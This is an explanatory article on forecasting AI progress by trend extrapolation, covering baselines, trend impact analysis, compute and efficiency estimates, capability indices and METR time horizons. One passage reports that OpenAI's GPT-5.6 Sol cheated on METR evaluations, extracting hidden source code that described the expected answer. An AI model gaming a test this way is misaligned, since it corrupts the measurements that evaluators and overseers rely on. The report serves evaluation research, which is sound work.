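# Trend extrapolation and time-series baselines in AI scenario forecasting

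## What is a baseline projection, and how are events added to it?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by carrying the pattern in its past measurements forward. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to quantities such as the computation used to train a model (training compute, or just compute), developers' spending, and models' test scores. The result is a baseline projection, which is the path the quantity will take if the pattern holds and nothing in particular interferes. Forecasters then ask how events, or discrete developments, would change that path. Examples of events are a law that pauses large training runs, a shortage of chips, and software that takes over AI research. A scenario describes a future in which a baseline and some events play out together, although published AI scenarios often leave the baseline implicit.

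Little of this is specific to AI. Futures researchers, actuaries and climate scientists developed the procedure and most of its terms.

### Growth factors, doubling times and log charts

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity in date order, such as the compute used in each year's largest training run. Mills and Bishop (2000), in *Applied Futurism*, a study note for actuaries, define a trend as an incremental change that runs over most of the period under study, and an event as a sudden, notable change within a short part of it. The distinction therefore depends on the length of the period. A two-year chip embargo is an event in a twenty-year projection, but it would last for most of a three-year one. Extrapolating means extending the trend beyond the last measurement.

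Many AI series multiply from year to year, so forecasters describe them with a growth factor, which is the value at the end of a year divided by the value at its start. A factor of 5, or "5x a year", is an increase of 400%. The doubling time carries the same information in another form. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, then

yearly growth factor = 2^(365/*d*)

and, in the other direction, *d* = 365 × ln 2 / ln(yearly growth factor).

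| Doubling time | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|
| 365 days | 2x |
| 183 days | 4x |
| 157 days | 5x |
| 122 days | 8x |
| 91 days | 16x |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth. Shortening the doubling time from 122 days to 91 doubles the yearly growth factor, and after three years the faster path is eight times as high as the slower one.

On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, this kind of growth looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical. A log scale spaces the axis by ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and a constant growth factor appears as a straight line. The slope of that line is the log growth rate, the logarithm of the yearly factor (about 1.61 for 5x, in natural logarithms). Halving the log growth rate doubles the doubling time and reduces the yearly factor to its square root, rather than to half.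 For growth of 5x a year, the doubling time rises from 157 days to 314 and the yearly factor falls to about 2.24x.

### Baselines, forecasts and scenarios

Different fields use the terms "projection," "forecast," "scenario" and "baseline" differently. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, part of the third assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives workable definitions. A projection is any description of the future and the path leading to it, and a forecast is a projection that someone has labeled the most likely. A scenario is a coherent and plausible picture of one possible future, with no claim that it is likely. A baseline is the reference point for measuring change, and it can be either present conditions or a projected future.

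So someone can publish a baseline without expecting it to come true. Mills and Bishop mention projections, current when they wrote, that the US Social Security trust fund would run out in about 2030 as baby boomers retired. Legislators can use such a projection to see where the existing rules lead. It is still useful if they respond by changing the rules and the fund survives.

*Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an OTexts online textbook, contrasts forecasts based on scenarios, which may have a low probability, with methods meant to produce a likely outcome. The textbook adds that forecasters usually present a best, a middle and a worst case. Being between the other two does not make the middle case the most probable, though readers tend to take it for the forecast.

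Some authors treat a forecast and a baseline as the same thing. The *Foresight Dictionary* defines forecasting as the prediction of a "surprise-free" future, which other writers call a baseline. Readers of an AI scenario therefore have to check whether its author thinks the baseline is likely or only finds it a convenient starting point.

### Three kinds of baseline

A pure extrapolation extends past trends without accounting for anything people expect to happen. *Producing State of the Future Indexes Using the International Futures Model* (2024) describes a typical procedure, in which analysts usually collect 20 years of data for a forecast 10 years ahead and project each variable with simple equations. Analysts must still choose how a trend will continue. According to *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, most time-series methods extend a trend at full strength however far ahead they forecast.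 In the paper's tests on 1,001 series, a method that gradually damped erratic trends was more accurate than models with a linear trend, particularly at long range.

A "current policies continue" baseline holds the rules fixed and lets everything else change. The social security projection is an example, since it keeps the law as it is while the population ages. This differs from pure extrapolation. Suppose a government has tightened its controls on chip exports every year for five years. Extrapolating chip sales from those years carries the effect of the tightening forward, while a current-policies baseline holds the controls at today's level. The two projections can differ considerably, even though both describe a world in which nothing new happens.

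A dynamic base case comes from a model whose variables affect each other. The Pardee Center's *What is the "Base Case" Forecast?* describes one from International Futures, a simulation of world development run at the University of Denver. This base case assumes "no major policy changes, no significant unforeseen disasters, no technological game changers", so it overlaps with the current-policies kind. The Center contrasts its model, which recalculates growth as conditions change, with baselines that merely extend each variable. It also calls its base case a forecast, which is a stronger claim than calling it only a reference path.

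Mills and Bishop show with a small example how much the choice of baseline can matter. They start with a world population of 5.7 billion, with 30 births and 14 deaths a year per thousand people. If both rates stay fixed, the population grows by 1.6% a year and reaches about 28 billion after a century. They then change the model so that the death rate rises as the population nears 15 billion, their assumed limit for the planet. Growth now slows to zero at just over 10 billion, where deaths equal births. Both versions have the same starting population and initial growth rate, and neither includes an event.

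The same thing can happen in a projection of AI compute. A model that links spending to revenue may produce a slowdown even with no events added. An analyst who then adds "investors lose patience" as an event has to check whether the baseline already accounts for it.

### Trend impact analysis

The standard procedure for adding events to a baseline is trend impact analysis, one of several methods associated with the American futurist Theodore Gordon. Jerome Glenn, director of the futures-research organisation The Millennium Project, lists it among Gordon's contributions in a tribute the organisation published in 2024. Mills and Bishop date the method to the late 1970s, when surprises had become frequent enough to embarrass forecasters who relied on smooth curves.

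In *Real Time Delphi Study of Four Economic Variables*, conducted for two actuarial societies, Gordon (2020) applied the method to US inflation, Treasury yields, stock returns and corporate bond yields. About 30 actuaries and futurists answered online questionnaires and could see the group's responses as they worked.

An analyst can make a baseline projection by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Gordon's software tried about 75 equations on each series. The best fit for inflation was a sine wave that accounted for only 29% of the variation in the data (r² = 0.29). He used it anyway, so his inflation baseline swings between roughly 1.5% and 2.8% until 2029. Gordon openly acknowledges that this step is weak. Two curves can fit the same history well and then diverge, so the choice of curve largely determines the baseline. For corporate bonds, the project's oversight group preferred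 the panel's direct estimates to the fitted curve.

To list the events, the oversight group merged about 90 possible developments from the panel's comments into 28. Mills and Bishop advise that each event should be plausible, capable of a significant effect, and verifiable in retrospect. The last condition can be hard to apply. Gordon's list included a pandemic that kills 1% of the world's population, and the study ended a few weeks before COVID-19 became a global emergency. The list in a sense anticipated COVID-19, but the disease killed well under 1% of humanity, so the event as worded did not happen.

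**The experts describe each event in numbers.** They estimate how probable it is by various dates, how long after the event its effect on the quantity starts, peaks and settles, and how large the effect is at its peak and in the long run. Mills and Bishop give a made-up case in which the event has a probability of 15% by 2000, 25% by 2010 and 50% by 2020. Its effect starts after two years, peaks at +15% after five and settles at −5% after ten. The effect changes sign to show that an event can raise a quantity for a while but lower it in the long run.

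One of the events on Gordon's list was rapid growth in robotics and AI, with machines taking over a third of today's jobs. The panel put its likelihood before 2030 at 37.1% and expected its effect to peak in 2032, adding 5.3 percentage points to annual stock returns. Only seven people answered the question about stock returns, so that estimate is not precise to a tenth of a point.

The shortcut is to multiply each event's probability by its effect, allow for the delays, and add these expected values to the baseline. For the AI event and stock returns, the peak contribution is 0.371 × 5.3, or about 2 points. Because of the delay, a projection that ends in 2029 leaves out most of it.

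The fuller approach is a Monte Carlo simulation, which projects the future many times using random draws. The program moves forward one year at a time. For each event still pending, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event occurs if its probability is higher than that number. The program then adjusts the quantity for the events that occurred. Gordon ran the simulation 100 times and reported the median and the middle half of the results. A hundred runs is few by current standards. An event with a 6% probability, such as a US debt default in his study, will occur in only about six of them, so the extremes of the distribution depend on a handful of runs. To test a policy, the analyst changes the probabilities or effects it would alter and runs the simulation again.

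Gordon's surprise-free baseline was useful as a reference line, but Gordon's own probabilities implied that it was almost certain to be wrong as a forecast. If the 28 events were independent, the chance that none of them occurred before 2030 would be under 1%.

The simplest version of the method treats events as independent. Cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966, removes that assumption. For every pair of events, experts estimate how likely one would be if the other happened. A simulation then goes through the events in random order, draws whether each one happens, and updates the probabilities of the remaining events after each draw. In the sample matrix in Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), one event's probability rises from 25% to 60% once another has occurred.

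*Applied Futurism* calls trend impact analysis useful on balance, but concedes that any list of events is incomplete and that the probabilities, timings and effects are hard to estimate. The case for the method is that the alternatives are worse. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* points out that purely historical methods ignore unprecedented events, while purely qualitative ones lack a foundation in data. To improve the estimates, *A Study on Trend Impact Analysis Based of Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System* (Kim and Lee, 2023) proposes a machine-learning system that estimates how an event's probability changes over time and with its severity. Such refinements can make the estimates more systematic, but they don't identify events that forecasters have missed.

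Adding events to a baseline also risks counting the same thing twice, because a "surprise-free" curve is fitted to a history that contained many surprises. If chip shortages slowed the growth of compute in some of the fitted years, the average growth rate already reflects them. An ordinary chip shortage therefore doesn't belong on the list of events, though a much worse one might.

### A worked example

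Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year, a round number invented for this example, and an analyst wants the total growth over three years. The baseline is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125x.

The analyst lists one event, an embargo on advanced chips, and gives it a 40% probability. It can only happen at the end of the first year, and it would immediately and permanently halve the log growth rate. If the embargo happens, growth in the second and third years drops from 5x to about 2.24x each, and total growth over the three years is 5 × 2.24 × 2.24, or about 25x.

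In a simulation of 10,000 runs, about 6,000 will end at 125x and about 4,000 at 25x, with none in between. The analyst wants to publish a single number and has at least three to choose from.

| Statistic | Calculation | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle run when all runs stand in order of size | 125x |
| Mean | 0.6 × 125 + 0.4 × 25 | 85x |
| Geometric mean | 125^0.6 × 25^0.4 = 5^2.6 | about 66x |

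The median is identical to the baseline because more than half of the runs have no embargo, and the median does not depend on how far the others fall below the baseline. The median can also change abruptly. Raising the probability of the embargo from 49% to 51% lowers the median from 125x to 25x, but lowers the mean only from 76x to 74x.

The mean and the geometric mean both include the embargo but weigh it differently. The expected-value shortcut multiplies the embargo's effect by its 40% probability and subtracts the result from the baseline. In ordinary units, the embargo reduces growth from 125x to 25x, a loss of 100x, so the analyst subtracts 40x and gets 85x. On a log scale, the embargo removes one of three factors of five, so she subtracts 0.4 of a factor and gets 2.6 factors, or about 66x. Her rule and beliefs are the same in both calculations, and the results differ only because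 she measured the effect in different units.

The timing of the embargo also matters. If it can only come at the end of the second year, the branch with the embargo ends at 56x instead of 25x. The mean rises to 97x and the geometric mean to 91x, while the median stays at 125x.

Which number to report depends on the purpose. Someone budgeting for electricity, where cost rises roughly in proportion to compute, needs the mean because the rare large outcomes would be expensive. The geometric mean corresponds to the average number of doublings, so it suits comparison with a straight line on a log chart. The median is meant to mark the value that growth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, but it does this poorly when there are only two possible outcomes. No run produces growth of either 85x or 66x.

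Two forecasters may therefore agree completely even if one publishes "125x" and the other "66x". Readers can't tell unless each forecaster says which statistic the number is. In a case like this one, it would be better to publish both branches with their probabilities.

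## Which AI indicators are extrapolated, and how are they measured?

The embargo example used an assumed growth rate of 5x a year for training compute. For a real baseline, forecasters must get the growth rate from data, and most of the data are estimates. Some series track the inputs to AI, namely training compute, spending, computation per dollar, and the efficiency of training methods. Others track capability, or what the finished systems can do. The way analysts construct either kind of series affects how fast it seems to grow.

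### Training compute, spending and hardware prices

Analysts count training compute in arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. If a developer publishes the size of the model and the amount of training text, analysts can use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

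Analysts can also estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so the analyst might assume they average 40% of peak speed, which gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 30% would give 2.3 × 10^25, and 50% would give 3.9 × 10^25.

Developers of closed models seldom publish the numbers needed for these calculations. Analysts must guess compute from the size of a company's data centers or the length of a training run, so the newest points on a compute chart are often the least certain. They could also infer compute from a model's test scores, but using that estimate to study how scores depend on compute would be circular.

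The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times hardware price-performance, the FLOP that each dollar buys. If, for illustration, spending grew 3x a year and price-performance grew 1.4x a year, compute would grow 4.2x a year.

Companies report their investment in data centers, but they rarely separate spending on training from spending on serving customers. Price-performance depends on whether the analyst uses purchase prices or rental rates, and on the precision of the arithmetic, since chips run faster with less precise numbers.

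A newer spending series covers the use of AI in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. OpenAI valued this usage at the list prices it charges customers, not at its own cost. The series is also far too short to extrapolate. If usage kept growing by 62% a month, it would reach about $780,000 a day for the median researcher within a year.

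### Algorithmic efficiency

Training methods improve over time, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated this decline in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using data from the research institute Epoch AI. Their central estimate is that the compute required falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a plausible range from 1x (no improvement) to 50x.

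They relate a model's capability score *C* to its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, the researchers used families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, because differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. They then calculated *b* for the leading models and measured how much it rose each year (Δ*b*). The yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δ*b*/*k*), or about 6x with their average values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*.

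Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all open models from Meta, with four models in each.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

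A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes little to capability, better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress, so Δ*b* rises. The formula then divides this larger number by a smaller *k*. The researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low *k*, and they are suspicious of the result.

The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. The 6x figure comes from tracking the most capable models over time. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, whatever their size, raises the central estimate to 9x. Both estimates assume that *k* stays constant, which would be wrong if new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

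Their numbers also allow a rough check on the growth of training compute. They found that the capability score of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. Better algorithms account for 0.297 a year, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. Dividing by *k* and taking the exponential gives compute growth of about 4.5x a year. The individual families give 3.5x to 4.3x, so the estimate is fairly stable.

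Growth estimates vary much more for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. By the same arithmetic, it grows about 16x a year with the *k* from LLaMA 2 and nearly 100x with the *k* from LLaMA 3.1. Forecasters who agree on the growth of physical compute can therefore have very different baselines for effective compute.

Data from inside the companies could narrow the range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To estimate efficiency from such a series, analysts would also need to know how much compute went into each model.

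### From benchmark scores to a capabilities index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually scored as the percentage a system gets right. Scores are easy to collect, but they cannot rise above 100%, so a steady trend in capability doesn't produce a steady trend in scores. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is again the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

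Suppose capability rises by 0.55 a year and α is 5, a value invented for this example. If the leading model scores 50% in the third year, the scores over five years are 0.4%, 6%, 50%, 94% and 99.6%. A straight line through the second, third and fourth years would give 138% for the fifth.

Converting scores back into capability helps only when the scores are well away from either end of the scale. In this example, the difference between 99% and 99.6% represents about four months of progress, but on a test of 200 questions it is about one question. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep even a perfect model below 100%. At the low end, a model can score 25% by guessing on a test with four options per question.

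The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It applies the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted the equation above jointly to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores do not matter much as long as the benchmarks overlap in which models were tested on them. An early model may have been tested only on easy benchmarks and a recent one only on hard benchmarks, but the two can still be compared through models from the years between, which were tested on some of each.

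The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Differences between models are therefore meaningful, but ratios are not. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65 (the published ECI uses a different scale). OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them, but it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "66% more capable" than GPT-4.

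The method reduces each model to one number, although models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The method also uses average benchmark scores instead of results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence.

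The index also has more than one version. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version grew by 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 for Epoch's. The two figures cover different periods, with OpenAI's starting in August 2025 and Epoch's in late 2024.

The trend also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on a METR report about Anthropic, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He writes that including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for an acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's evaluators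 had found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures capability in units that are easier to interpret. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system is expected to complete half the time. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works for two hours.

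The calculation starts with a set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get valid times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

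For each AI system, METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a human the time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The fit finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so one type of problem doesn't dominate.

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

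80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so systems with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons.

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 1 | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 | 12 hours | 6 hours |

The top row is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The 12-hour figure would badly mislead someone who wants to know what such a system can do fairly reliably.

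The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### How much analysis choices change the horizon

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A regularization term, which penalizes extreme parameter values, had made all of the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. In a research note that month, METR examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results.

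| Choice | 50% horizons of recent models | 80% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | up to 20% lower | generally higher |
| Other curves | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | mostly lower |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller effect |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

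The shape of the curve matters because AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts about one failure in 720 attempts at a one-minute task. If a system fails more often than that, the fit flattens the entire curve. A slope of 0.6 predicts about one failure in 50, but the flatter curve also tends to reach 50% success at a longer task length.

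METR showed that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's headline 50% horizon. When it altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system predicted them best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system mostly adds noise.

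A developer could have trained a model on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, so restricting the analysis to private tasks checks for contamination. The restriction makes little difference for most systems, but it lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% for the previous model, Opus 4.5, to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

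The task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the best systems.

To estimate this bias, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended that relationship backward to zero noise. This method extrapolates beyond the data, which is why the range in the table is so wide.

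METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, and these intervals often range from half the estimate to double it.

METR's original 2025 analysis put the doubling time at about seven months, with a possible speed-up to about four months in 2024, as Ho and colleagues note. At the four-month pace, a 20% reduction in the horizon equals five to six weeks of progress, and the 40% reduction for Opus 4.6 equals about three months. Several of these corrections affect recent systems more than older ones, so they make growth look slower as well as lowering the trend line, whereas reducing every horizon by the same percentage would only lower the line.

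### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with data on 26 AI systems. METR's model can be written in terms of the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

log-odds of success = ability − β × log(human time)

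Nguyen and Fithian replaced log(human time) with a flexible curve that never decreases and is the same for every AI system. A fuller version of the model also allows individual tasks to be harder or easier than expected from their length, and allows related tasks to share some of that difference. The new models predicted held-out results better overall than the logistic curves did.

They found that task difficulty barely rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of task length, as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

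GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the systems between it and GPT-5 crossed nearly all of the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability multiplies the horizon. Some of the growth in those years may reflect the tasks more than the systems. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fit doesn't use release dates. But their result means that a straight line on METR's chart isn't evidence of steady progress in underlying ability.

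### Longer tasks and real work

A time horizon has no fixed maximum like the 100% on a benchmark, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. No task in the suite examined in its March note is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Adding longer tasks extends the range, but it also changes the test partway through the series. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. Most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2 or GPT-3, so a chart that goes back to 2019 has to combine results from two suites.

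Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Systems did worse where the work required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found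 none of the designs useful.

Work inside companies tends to be messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI's data also come from real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

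METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough time horizons if one treats the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises by a factor of 2.6, from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because both 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks in the data and two points per curve are too few to check the fit.

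Even so, the calculation shows how the choice of success rate can change the apparent speed of progress. It also fits the commentator Naam's argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR warns against reading its results as a measure of all work. It expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it has found similar exponential trends in other domains.

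## How is a growth rate estimated, and how much does the chosen period matter?

METR's method gives each AI system a time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. Analysts usually estimate the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons. In a long projection, an error in the line's slope shifts the forecast date far more than an error in its height. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original paper on the subject, illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, a system with a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would arrive eight doublings, or 4.8 years, after o1. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years.

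### Fitting a line to the logarithms

Kwa and colleagues fit this equation:

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

Here α sets the height of the line and β is its slope. Each model has a residual, which is the gap between its actual log horizon and the line's value on its release date. Least-squares regression picks the α and β that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The slope has a simple formula:

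β = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / Σ(*x* − x̄)²

In this formula, *x* is a model's release date in days, *y* is its log horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 / β. With base-2 logarithms, each unit of *y* is one doubling, so the doubling time is 1/β.

Because the regression uses logarithms, a model with twice the predicted horizon counts as much as a model with half the predicted horizon. Models released long before or long after the average date have the most influence.

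This example calculation uses four rows from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update that introduced the current task suite. The values predate METR's March correction.

| Model | Release | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | Log to base 2 | Fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 84 |
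| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 294 |

The slope is 0.00659 doublings a day, so the doubling time is 1/0.00659, or 152 days. Fitting only the three rows after GPT-4 gives 111 days. GPT-4 has this much influence because it came out almost two years before the others.

### What R² does and does not show

Analysts often report R² with a fitted line. It is the share of the variation in the log values that the line accounts for:

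R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means that every point is on the line. The line fitted to all four rows has an R² of 0.99, and the line fitted to the three rows without GPT-4 has an R² of 0.97. Their doubling times still differ by 41 days, so a high R² doesn't mean that the data determine the growth rate precisely.

Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for an exponential trend fitted to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. Horizons rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes over that period, or nearly 12 doublings. Over a rise this large, a model can be a whole doubling away from the fitted trend without lowering R² by much. The high R² is evidence against linear growth, which fits the same data poorly, but it is much weaker evidence on whether growth sped up partway through.

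A high R² is also easier to get with few data points. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to many AI indicators in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Three of their results show that R² is a poor measure of precision.

| Indicator | Points | R² | Doubling or halving time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU, a knowledge test | 5 | 0.96 | 3.3 months (2.5 to 5.1) |
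| Number of parameters in frontier models | 40 | 0.66 | 8.9 months (7.2 to 11.6) |
| Private investment in AI robotics | 7 | 0.80 | 9.5 months (6.1 to 21.9) |

The parameter series has the lowest R² of the three but the narrowest interval relative to its estimate, because it has 40 points.

O'Neill and colleagues also used R² to select indicators. From 298 series, they discarded any with an R² below 0.5 or a very wide interval, then chose 12 of the remaining 158 for their chart. Because of this selection, the chart can show how fast those 12 grew but not how common exponential growth is among AI indicators.

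### Estimating growth from two points

A quicker method uses only the first and last values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes 273 days later:

doubling time = 273 / log₂(320/60) = 273 / 2.415 ≈ 113 days

This is close to the 111 days from the three-row regression, but the agreement is partly luck. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 gives 89 days, and from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 gives 188. All three estimates come from the same nine months.

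Any error in either endpoint also changes the estimated doubling time. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. The doubling time would be 193 days if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were 160 minutes, and 80 days if it were 640 minutes.

That range overstates the problem somewhat, because METR's errors tend to affect all models in the same direction. Tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise every model's horizon, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

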